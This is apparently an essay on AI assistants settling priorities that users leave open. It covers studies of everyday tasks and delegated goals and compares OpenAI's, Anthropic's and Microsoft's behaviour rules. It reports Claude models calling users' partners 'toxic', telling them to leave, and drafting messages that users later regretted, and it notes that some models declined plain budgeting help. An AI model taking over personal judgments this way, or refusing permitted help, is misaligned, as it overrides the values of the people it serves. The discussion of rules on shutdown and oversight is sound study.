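GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, largely by repeating potions they had already solved. Their scores then fell in a surprise test that covered all six potions. Most of the models, though not GPT-5, also favoured the first potion on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people and learned nearly every recipe. Brewing potions is very different from running a company, so the experiment is only weak evidence about business goals. It does suggest that asking the same model again, or asking it on behalf of another firm, won't produce the variety that asking another person would.

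Switching to another developer's model does not guarantee a different answer either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended requests.

Advice that is good for one firm can be bad when all its competitors follow it too. Suppose customers spend 60 per cent of their money on premium locks and 40 per cent on cheap ones, and the firms selling each kind share that money equally. If all five lock makers follow advice to differentiate by selling premium locks, each gets 12 per cent of the market. Any one of them could get 40 per cent by switching to cheap locks. The market settles when three firms sell premium locks and two sell cheap ones, because each then gets 20 per cent. An adviser that tells every firm the same thing can't produce that result, even if its reasoning is sensible for each firm on its own.

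The danger could be smaller than this example implies, because firms that are all advised to "differentiate" may still design different locks. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, between 2019 and mid-2026. The submissions grew more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no evidence that they grew more alike in approach.

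Firms' strategies are likely to vary less if the models advising them share an attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster argue that when many choices in a market are delegated to models, the models' default attitude to risk affects how the whole market allocates resources. If most firms take advice from cautious models, risky projects may be harder to fund, even where individual owners would gladly have backed them. None of these studies followed real companies that had taken a model's strategic advice, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some of the sameness would exist without AI, because consultants and business schools also spread fashions in strategy.

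### A better first reply

If no shareholder agreement or earlier plan sets an aim, the AI can reply to the lock company with three short strategies and the aim each one serves.

| If you most want | Then | What it costs you |
|---|---|---|
| Income over the next five years | Keep the present range and stop developing new locks | Rivals may overtake you |
| The largest profits after ten years | Develop the electronic lock | Two years of losses, and it may fail |
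| Security for the 40 jobs | Make locks under contract for bigger brands | Lower profits and less independence |

Below the table, the AI can ask, "Which would you regret most: two years of losses, missing the market for electronic locks, or laying people off?" Each answer points to one of the strategies. Even an owner who has never thought about a time horizon or an attitude to risk can probably answer this question in a minute. If the user is a hired manager, the AI should add that the board may need to answer.

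The three plans have to be real alternatives. A model with a strong preference for the long term could easily write three versions of a ten-year plan and give them different names. Romasanta and colleagues suggest asking for strong arguments in favour of the less fashionable option, and the AI can provide these without being asked. The owner can also give the model the same plans in a different order. If the recommendation changes, the order was probably deciding it.

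Many clients would find this reply irritating, because they pay an adviser to take a position and a list of options leaves the hardest part undone. Some owners have put off the decision for years and want somebody to push them. Others will answer the question badly because they don't know what they'd regret until it happens.

The AI can recommend a strategy and still show the owner which aim it assumed and why. Below the table it might write, "I'd develop the electronic lock, because you mentioned that your daughter will take over the company. If you'd rather have the income now, I'd keep the present range." If the owner replies "fine, go ahead", the AI can write the full plan without asking anything more.

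A good human consultant does much the same in a first meeting, and then argues hard for one way of reaching the aim. That position is valuable if the consultant would have taken a different one for a different company. Clients can also choose a consultant whose views they already know, such as one with a reputation for cutting costs. An owner who consults a model usually doesn't know its leanings, and may mistake a stock answer for a judgement about his company.

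## Inboxes, budgets and life decisions

An AI that drafts a strategy for the lock company has to work out whether it serves the owner, the staff or the board. That question is usually easier in private life. A woman who asks an AI to sort her inbox is entitled to decide which of her emails matter, or to leave that decision to the AI. It is harder to tell how much she would mind if the AI chose badly, or chose well without consulting her. She may never want to think about the order of her emails again, but she probably has views about which pleasures to give up when money is short. She could say "Just tell me what to do" about either of these, or about whether to leave her husband, a decision that will shape the rest of her life.

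### Thirty everyday tasks

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave six AI models and 100 people in the United States the same 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight, splitting a maths class into study groups and copyediting a note to a babysitter. Each model did each task 100 times, starting afresh each time. On 21 tasks, all six models differed from the people by more than chance would explain. On 27, some of the models differed from one another.

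In the email task, the prompt listed eight subject lines and asked for them in order of urgency. Two, a project deadline and Monday's team meeting, were plainly about work. A third, an invitation to discuss "our new opening" over coffee, might have been. The other five were a coffee catch-up next week, appeals from a church and an animal rescue, a community clean-up and a dinner for volunteers. The people never gave the non-work emails high priority. The models did, at very different rates, which for the coffee catch-up ranged from 15 to 100 per cent across models.

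Even when a request names "urgency" as the priority, it leaves a lot open. The church asks for a donation today in its subject line, so a literal reader could put that email above a meeting on Monday. A job seeker would open the email about the new position first. The people in the study apparently took "urgent" to mean that work comes first, which is a good guess for most office workers but a bad one for the retired man who organises the clean-up.

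In the budget task, people and models had to find $200 of savings in a household's monthly spending. The household spent $1,000 on rent, $900 on groceries, $500 on restaurants and $200 on petrol, and gave $50 each to a church and an animal rescue. Two-thirds of the people took the largest cut from restaurants. Some people reduced the rent, but no model ever did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 2 saved the right amount. The other three models saved the wrong amount or declined to give financial advice.

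Leaving the rent alone is reasonable if the household has a lease, but it rules out moving somewhere cheaper or taking in a lodger. Some people would make one of those large changes to keep giving to their church. The answer had to be only a list of categories and amounts, so a model had no room to mention the options it had ruled out.

The models' default priorities were easier to see in tasks with a price attached.

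| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit basket: $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude 3.5 Sonnet always did; the others did at most 5% of the time |
| Batteries: $15 from a shop that protects privacy or $12.50 from one that sells customer data | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
| The flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% chose it | From 0% to about 50% |
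| Tip on a restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% to 18.9% on average |

A model's choices can differ from people's without being wrong. Every model paid more for the batteries, as did 70 per cent of people. This still counted as a significant difference because the people were split and the models weren't. A model that always pays more gives 70 per cent of users what they would have chosen. A model that matched the human split by paying more at random seven times in ten would do so for only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Arunasalam and colleagues likewise write that if 60 per cent of people would buy the greener product, an assistant shouldn't buy it with 60 per cent probability. It should find out whether this user buys greener products.

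The people disagreed too much for any single default to suit them all. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.14 across the 22 tasks with distinct answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Yet the models rarely asked questions, though GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro occasionally asked how much the user wanted to tip or which shares interested them. No model gave an obvious warning that its answer depended on a value judgement.

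The researchers queried these models in August and September 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current assistant would rank the same emails. All six models also changed their answers substantially in the tasks where the researchers reordered the options, and some 2026 models did the same when choosing between sooner and later payments. The people's answers aren't outdated in the same way, but choosing a flight in a survey is easier than paying for one, and participants may have picked whatever looked most virtuous.

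### Goals that an AI wrote

An errand like buying a fruit basket ends with the purchase, but a personal goal is useful only if the person acts on it, perhaps for months. A well-written goal is therefore worth very little if that person doesn't care about it.

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when an AI writes people's goals for them. They filed their main predictions before collecting data, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. In early 2026, 470 American adults who hadn't yet made New Year's resolutions wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Half then read a short explanation of the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of their own. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so both groups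 did a similar amount of typing.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals | Size of the difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Feeling that the goals are one's own, out of 7 | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| "What I truly want", out of 7 | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving them, out of 7 | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |

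The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For ownership, the averages differ by 2.03 points and the spread (the pooled standard deviation) is about 1.47, so *d* is 1.38. If scores followed a bell curve, there would be about an 83 per cent chance that a random person who wrote her own goals felt more ownership than a random person who received the AI's.

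A larger *d* doesn't always mean a larger gap in points. The AI's goals scored only about one point higher for quality, but *d* is 2.26 because the quality scores varied so little, especially those of the AI's goals. Another AI model gave these scores, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals found much the same advantage.

Two weeks later, 332 participants came back, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6 per cent of those who had received the AI's. Those who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have made them easier to remember.

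Receiving goals chosen by the AI may have done harm in two ways, and the experiment can't separate them. The AI may have picked the wrong goals, because the reflection questions didn't mention goals and GPT-5.2 had to decide which parts of a person's year called for action. For example, a woman who wrote about a promotion, a house move and a quarrel with her sister might have received a career goal when she most wanted to end the quarrel. People may also have cared less about even the right goals because they hadn't done the thinking themselves.

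Chi and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their analysis, the loss of ownership accounts for nearly all of the difference in commitment, importance and confidence. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who had received the wrong goals would probably have rated them lower on every question. Ownership explained about a third of the difference in the steps people took over the following two weeks.

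The best fix depends on which explanation is right. If the AI mostly picks the wrong goals, it could offer six and let the user choose three. If people need to do the thinking themselves, a longer list won't help much, and the AI should ask for a rough draft and improve it. Chi and colleagues recommend starting from the user's draft but didn't test this approach. They cite an earlier experiment in which a chatbot guided people through writing their own goals. The goals improved, but people didn't become more committed to them.

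The study's participants hadn't asked an AI for goals and couldn't change the ones it wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for goals after struggling to write their own might feel differently about them. The study also had no group without goals. People given the AI's goals acted on an average of 1.43 of the three, which may be more than they would have done without any.

The people with the most reason to ask for help may also lose the most by it. The drop in ownership was about 55 per cent larger among participants with little general confidence in their own abilities than among those with a lot. An AI that responds to their hesitation by taking over the whole job is especially likely to weaken the goal.

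### "What should I do?" in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people hand their personal decisions to an AI, which experiments can't show. It used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. A Claude model screened out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

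Two of the three problems they looked for concern priorities, and the third is false beliefs about the world. *Value judgment distortion* means that a person's judgments about right, wrong or what matters don't reflect their own values. *Action distortion* means that what a person does, or has an AI do, goes against those values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest has no time to comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to write the comment. If the comment doesn't say what she thinks, her action is distorted even though her values are intact.

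The researchers rated each conversation's potential for distortion, from none to severe. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential for action distortion. Regularly handing over significant decisions by asking "what should I do" counts as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. For value judgements, saying "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as moderate, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe. Anthropic published the rates in its summary of the research.

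| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a round number for illustration, and at that volume there would be about 48,000 severe cases daily for value judgements and 17,000 for actions.

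The rates vary widely by subject. Counting all three problems, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure nearer 9.5 per cent. The rate was roughly 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, about 1.2 per cent for business and finance, and well under 1 per cent for software development.

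In the severe cases about relationships, users asked "does he love me" and "am I wrong" as well as "what should I do". Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users "you must leave" or "block them". It rarely asked what the users wanted from a relationship or would put up with, and most of them accepted its judgment.

In other conversations, Claude wrote whole messages for users to send to people they were dating, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users replied "perfect", and some of the most dependent ones asked about everything, including "should I shower or eat first". Most of these users kept returning for the next instruction rather than handing over bigger decisions as the conversation went on, so no single request looked like a decision to let Claude run a relationship.

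People who make requests like these are delegating very personal judgments without saying so. Answering "should I text him back?" requires weighing pride against affection, or safety against hope. An AI that replies with only a yes or no decides how much each of these matters without telling the person.

Sharma and colleagues measure the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what happened after the chat ended. For example, a message that Claude wrote may have said exactly what the sender wanted to say. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. That control creates potential for harm, but the patient is harmed only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers to be in his own interest.

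The rates therefore don't measure damage. A woman who asks ten sensible questions and gets answers she'd stand by years later could still raise the count. But each conversation is separate in the data, so a man who opens a new chat on ten mornings to ask for one instruction may look like ten casual users.

In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, the study found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The true figure is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but these would be harder to spot, because someone whose values have shifted will judge the outcome by the new ones and may be satisfied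 with it. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average.

### The case for letting the AI decide

Sharma and colleagues' account leaves room for people to hand some personal decisions to an AI. They write that deferring to someone is neither a sign of disempowerment in itself nor "inherently problematic". Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill isn't always a loss of power either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go. The test is whether the person ends up with true beliefs and with judgements and actions that fit her values.

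By that standard, a lot of deference is harmless or good. A tired parent who lets an AI plan the week's dinners gives up choices she never wanted to make and has more attention left for choices she cares about. Someone who has argued with himself about a job offer for a month may already know all his reasons and just want the matter settled. If the AI responds by asking "what matters most to you?", he still has the problem he came with. Sharma and colleagues quote a dependent user who wrote, "I can not make a decision and just cry". A question about values would probably not help that person at that moment.

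People also say they want to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, drawn from a set of 45 in nine areas of life, and rated how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). In 41 per cent of cases people wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16 per cent they wanted it to do none.

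Respondents were most willing to hand over travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). Medicine, creative work and professional tasks averaged just under 2. Even for mental health, more than two-thirds wanted at least a little help from an AI.

People's preferences varied within each area as well as between areas. In personal finance, 19 per cent wanted the AI to do nothing and 17 per cent wanted it to do everything. An assistant that treats all household budgets alike will go against the wishes of at least one of those groups.

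People wanted to hand over more if they trusted the AI more, had already used it for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. The worry about fulfilment fits the experiment on goals, since people may value choosing for themselves even when they'd choose no better than the AI.

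Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some AI involvement, in an open question, how the AI should do the task. Of the usable answers, 66 per cent asked for help or guidance, 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the work itself, and about a quarter asked for both. One person wanted an AI to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers conclude that people like to hand over the work and keep the final say. That may be right, but only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly kept review, approval or the last word for a human. The question didn't ask who should have the final say, so we can't infer much from the answers that didn't mention it.

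The survey has other weaknesses as evidence for deference. The tasks were hypothetical, and 62 per cent of respondents had a positive view of AI. Respondents also said how much of the work an AI should do, not who should set the priorities. In about 16 per cent of the open answers, they asked for the AI to adapt to their own preferences, history or circumstances, which means delegating the work but keeping their own priorities.

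So an AI should respect a person's stated wish to be told what to do, but within limits. Like the owner of the lock company, she usually doesn't know the model's default priorities, so her agreement to follow them is only partly informed. Sharma and colleagues say that giving up authority is most likely to do harm when people do it without informed consent or safeguards. They also point out that small departures from a person's values can add up, because each choice changes the situation in which she makes the next.

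There is little evidence that relying on AI makes people happier in the long run. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible lasting benefit to well-being. This weakens the argument that an AI should take over because people will be better off for it. It isn't a reason to refuse to help, though, since most people ask for help with a particular problem and don't expect lasting happiness from it.

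### Sorting, budgeting and leaving

An assistant asked to sort an inbox should sort it without asking questions first. If the order is wrong, the user loses a minute, and answering a question could easily take her as long. The assistant can state its rule in one line, such as "Work deadlines first, then personal messages, then appeals." It should only reorder emails, because a charity appeal is easier to find at the bottom of the list than after it has been deleted. If the user moves the clean-up email to the top two weeks in a row, the assistant should remember that and stop mentioning it. It should still briefly explain an exception, as in "The email about a new opening might be a job offer, so I've put it second."

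For a household budget, the assistant should draft the plan and point out one choice it made. For the household in the study, it might write: "Cutting restaurants from $500 to $300 saves the full $200. I've left your two donations alone. If you'd rather eat out more, ending both donations would cover half of the $200." The user can accept this quickly. She can also see that the plan puts giving to the church and the animals ahead of dinner with friends, which she would have to work out herself from a list of new totals.

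Like a personal goal, the budget works only if somebody sticks to it. The experiment on goals didn't cover budgets, but it suggests that a user may keep to a plan better if she has made part of it. The assistant could choose $150 of the cuts and let her choose the last $50. If she says "no, just do it", it should finish the job. She may also share the money with someone who isn't in the conversation. The assistant can suggest that she check with that person before she cancels anything, which is little trouble for her and avoids letting one of them decide for both.

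If she asks whether to leave that partner, the assistant should first look for signs of danger. If she describes violence or threats, it should help her get safe before exploring her values. Sharma and colleagues make the same exception for people in acute crisis, because putting independence first could delay help they need.

If there are no signs of danger, the assistant should hand the decision back to her but still help her make it. It has heard only one side of the story, so it can't know whether the husband is cruel, depressed or just bad at answering messages, and it should say so instead of diagnosing him. It can explain what happens to a joint lease, what a separation might cost and what a counsellor does. The decision also depends partly on how much risk she can bear, because both leaving and staying are risky. Models differ in how much risk they favour by default, as the portfolio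 tests showed, and she has no reason to replace her own attitude to risk with a model's default.

The assistant can hand the decision back and still help her make it, by telling her what it has noticed and asking a question: "You've mentioned three times that you feel calmer when he's away, and once that you'd miss him. If nothing changed for a year, would you want to still be there?" The observations come from what she has said, and she can answer the question without a theory of marriage. If she can't answer it yet, the assistant can suggest steps she can undo, such as a weekend at her sister's or a first appointment with a counsellor.

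She may reply that she has thought about it for two years and wants an opinion. Refusing again would be evasive. The assistant can give her a definite answer that she can argue with, saying which way her own account seems to lean, what that reading depends on and what would change it: "From what you've told me, you sound closer to leaving. I'm giving a lot of weight to how often you've said you're lonely. If the loneliness is recent, I'd read it differently."

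If she then asks for a message to send him, the assistant should first ask her for a rough version, even two clumsy lines, and help her make it clearer. A message she didn't write might be kinder or better argued, but he will reply as if she meant every word, and she'll have to continue the conversation from there.

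## What developers' written rules tell models to do

An assistant has to be trained to distinguish tasks it can do without asking, such as sorting an inbox, from decisions it should hand back to the user, such as one about their marriage. Three companies have published long documents on how they want their models to behave: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct.

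All three documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI (2025), for example, acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Only tests can show how closely any model complies. Written rules still matter because users can learn from them what to expect, and critics can cite them when a model falls short.

### OpenAI: agree on the scope before acting

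The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

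OpenAI published this version on 27 October 2025 and updated it in December 2025 and August 2026. The entries for those updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and false premises and list no change to the rules on how far an assistant may act on its own.

OpenAI had added those rules in September 2025, once its models could act in the world as well as write. They require the assistant to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, which consists of the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money), and when it must stop for clarification or approval. In an example about a trip to London, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and asks the user to approve it. The hypothetical assistant that booked the Bora Bora trip would have broken this rule unless the traveller's silence counted as agreement.

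OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant working under a scope of work, and allows agreement on actions, sub-goals and costs to be "explicit or implicit". Some implicit agreement is hard to avoid, since nobody wants to approve a train ticket they have just asked for. But allowing it also permits many delegations that the user never stated, because a person who types "book it" has arguably agreed to whatever choices the booking involves.

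Approving a budget also leaves open how to spend it. The traveller's $4,000 could pay for a short stay in a comfortable hotel or a long one in a cheap room, and the assistant can't tell from her approval of the total which she'd prefer.

Another root rule forbids the assistant to pursue goals that its instructions don't entail, such as earning more money for OpenAI or avoiding shutdown. This is an important safeguard against a model pursuing its own goals, but it does little about default priorities. To follow the instruction "Triage these", the assistant has to put some ticket first, which requires giving severity some weight, but the instruction doesn't specify how much. A strict reading of the rule would stop the assistant from choosing a weight, so it could never finish the list. OpenAI presumably intends a looser reading that allows any weight that lets the assistant complete the task,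 so a steady tilt towards severe tickets isn't a forbidden goal.

The Model Spec addresses open priorities more directly in its guidance on uncertainty. If the assistant is unsure about something consequential, including the user's values, it should try to resolve the uncertainty and ask or state its assumptions as appropriate. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. To prevent such mistakes, the assistant should identify which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals".

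However, the assistant should also assume that the user wants what an average reasonable person would want, unless it has evidence otherwise. These two instructions are compatible when almost everyone wants the same thing. For example, the average person doesn't want to lose the files, so the assistant can leave them alone without asking.

The two instructions conflict when reasonable people disagree, as they did on most of the everyday tasks in the study by Arunasalam and colleagues. An assistant that assumes an average traveller will see no uncertainty to resolve and will pass over a more expensive flight with lower emissions without asking, although more than a quarter of the people in that study chose it. A sensible way to reconcile the instructions is to assume average preferences only where people mostly agree or a wrong guess would do little harm, and to raise the choice with the user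 where people are known to disagree.

The rule on side effects is easier to apply. The assistant should prefer reversible approaches, cause little disruption, and minimise and disclose irreversible steps. This form of limiting works well for files and bookings. It gives less protection with a ranking, because a ranking counts as reversible even if a busy manager would never change it.

### Anthropic: work out what the person needs

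Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look for several things in a request. The first is what the person immediately wants, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too freely. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want a few to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments.

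Claude should also consider final goals, the purposes behind the request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. It should consider unstated standards too, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. Finally, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If the programmer wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, it can object but should then do as asked.

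The ticket manager's immediate desire is an ordered list, and her final goal is probably to keep customers. Response times promised in a contract would be an unstated standard, and the order of the list is hers to decide unless her boss has reserved that decision. Most triage requests don't state this much, but a model that thought it through would often find the priority already settled.

The approach works less well when nobody has decided what the priorities are. The owner of the lock company may have no final goal, and a model that searches hard enough for one may invent it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by telling Claude not to assume too much about what people "really" want, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But a clearly worded request like "Draft our strategy" may not look ambiguous, even though it leaves the priorities open.

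Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, perhaps by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive step. This guidance comes close to surfacing and limiting, but it leaves Claude to decide when a choice of priorities is important enough to show.

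Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in Claude rather than write fixed rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions and asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

### Microsoft: fail the task before breaking the code

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The company was not yet training models on the draft, and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

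*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's main clauses. The code comes first, then the policies of operators (the organisations that deploy the model), then users' preferences. If a model could finish a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task. It must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.

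When the model works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition. Once it meets that condition, it can't continue or restart until somebody renews its authorisation. It should have no more access to a system than it needs, and it must flag any operation with lasting effects before running it.

These clauses give people a lot of control over what a model does, but less over what it treats as important. A manager who can interrupt the triage, read the logs and reverse the order may still look only at the finished list. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the clauses secure her formal authority, but real authority can still pass to the model.

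The stopping condition comes closest to setting priorities, because deciding when a job is finished can mean deciding what counts as success. For example, "Stop when you've dealt with every severe fault" makes severity the priority, while "Stop after two hours" only sets a time limit.

The code also covers less than its name suggests. Hennis points out that it applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to other models the company uses or hosts. Anyone who buys a Microsoft product would need to find out which model each feature uses before relying on the code.

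### Obedience and judgment as safeguards

All three companies want to stop an AI from choosing its own ends, but they disagree about how. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for obedience. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. A model that chose which instructions to obey would be using standards its developer had trained into it, and it would apply them across hundreds of millions of users.

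Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* takes a similar but broader view, rejecting an unbounded system "with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of one that works within limits.

Obedience also has practical advantages, including several that Anthropic attributes to fixed rules in general. Outsiders can predict what a rule requires and see when a model breaks it. They don't have to trust the model's good sense, and the model is harder for users to manipulate.

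Anthropic replies that rules fail in unforeseen situations, and that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's behavior more broadly. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person. The model may learn that it is the sort of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. Anthropic also worries about a model that cares only about conforming. If such a model rejected conformity in some situation, it would have no other values to restrain it.

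Anthropic also acknowledges the danger that an AI acting on its own best judgment could be wrong, and could impose that judgment on people who never asked for it. Its constitution therefore combines values with a strong priority on human oversight.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's essay about an earlier version of the spec, argues that a purely rule-based approach will fail as models become more capable. It also argues that by placing the other rules inside the chain of command, OpenAI lets whoever is at the top change them. A model's obedience may therefore protect people from the model's goals but not from those of the company in charge.

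The two companies' approaches differ less in practice than in principle, because OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, which takes judgment, and Anthropic sets some absolute prohibitions.

When instructions leave priorities open, a model can't settle them by obeying. It can always settle them with its own judgment, which is a drawback when the choice belongs to somebody else. A model with very good judgment would recognise this and hand the choice back, though a user can't know beforehand whether hers will.

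Judgment seems better suited than rules to noticing that a request leaves a priority open, because no list of phrases could cover every case. Telling the user about it is simple enough for a rule.

### Forty proposals from residents

Suppose a town council officer gives an assistant 40 proposals from residents and asks it to decide which the council should fund. Together the proposals would cost £2 million, and the council has £500,000. One is to spend £60,000 resurfacing a playground that about 900 people use. Another is to spend the same amount on a library lift for roughly 40 people who can't climb the stairs. The assistant will favour the playground if it ranks the two by number of users, but the lift if it puts people with the fewest alternatives first.

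Much depends on whether the assistant only writes a list or can also send letters awarding the money.

| Document | If the assistant only writes a list | If it can also send the award letters |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Ask about the priority, or state the one it assumed | Agree on the scope and seek approval before committing money |
| Claude's constitution | Judge what the officer needs, and ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous | Take special care before a step that is hard to undo |
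| Microsoft's draft, as Hennis describes it | No specific duty to state the priority | Surface the letters before sending them |

Under the Model Spec, the assistant would first look for instructions that settle the matter. It shouldn't take any from the proposals, because pasted documents have no authority by default. If a resident writes "this must come first," the assistant can weigh that as evidence of what residents want, but it isn't an order. Microsoft's draft treats the content of files the same way.

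The officer's own message has authority because she is the user, whatever her job. OpenAI assigns authority by the type of message, so a user's instruction counts the same whether it comes from a trainee or the mayor. A developer's instruction counts for more than a user's. If the firm that built the council's software had told the model to favour cheap projects, the officer couldn't override that, and she might never find out.

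Without such an instruction, the assistant has to decide whether its uncertainty is consequential. It plainly is when £500,000 of public money is at stake, so the assistant should state its assumption or ask. The standard of an average reasonable person doesn't help, because reasonable people differ about playgrounds and lifts, and it is unclear whose average to use. The Model Spec refers to the user's preferences, but the officer is choosing for a whole town, so her own preferences shouldn't decide the matter.

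OpenAI promises, among its highest-level commitments, not to allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". A council that asked residents for ideas and let a chatbot discard most of them might come uncomfortably close to that. But the commitment is too general to settle how an assistant should rank 40 proposals, and one council's request probably wouldn't breach it.

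Claude's constitution lists more for the assistant to consider. The officer's immediate desire is a list that fits the budget. Her final goal is probably a set of projects the council can defend at a public meeting, and her unstated standards would include keeping the list legal and not funding two buildings on the same plot. Whether the choice is within her purview depends on the council's rules, which the assistant may not have seen. Anthropic also wants Claude to be even-handed on political questions, and dividing public money between groups of residents is clearly political.

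A model that took this guidance seriously would probably draft a selection, name the priority behind it and ask whether the council had agreed on criteria. But another model could follow the same guidance, treat serving the most residents as the obvious aim and return 15 winners without comment. The constitution allows either response, so a resident who lost out would find it hard to show that the second model had broken any rule.

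Under Microsoft's ranking, the council would be the operator because it deploys the model, so any criteria it had already written down would outrank what the officer typed. OpenAI's developer level could serve the same purpose. But if the council has no policy, none of the clauses Hennis describes would require the model to point this out. Humans would still have control in the sense that the officer could stop the model at any moment, but the model would have chosen between the playground and the lift.

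Residents have no level of their own in OpenAI's or Microsoft's ranking. Anthropic tells Claude to care about people affected by its work, but Claude takes instructions only from Anthropic, operators and users. This is reasonable for most tasks, since an assistant can't take orders from everyone its work affects. For the council, though, it means residents can influence the priority only if the officer or the council involves them.

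### What an explicit rule would need

OpenAI says a model could in theory derive many of its default instructions from general principles. The company writes them down because deriving them during a conversation is impractical and makes the model's behaviour less predictable. The same argument supports writing a specific rule for requests that leave priorities open.

Such a rule should apply when a request asks the model to rank, choose, allocate or plan, and no instruction, policy or known preference settles what should count for more. This is a better trigger than the model's own uncertainty, because a model with a strong default may register no uncertainty and so would never ask.

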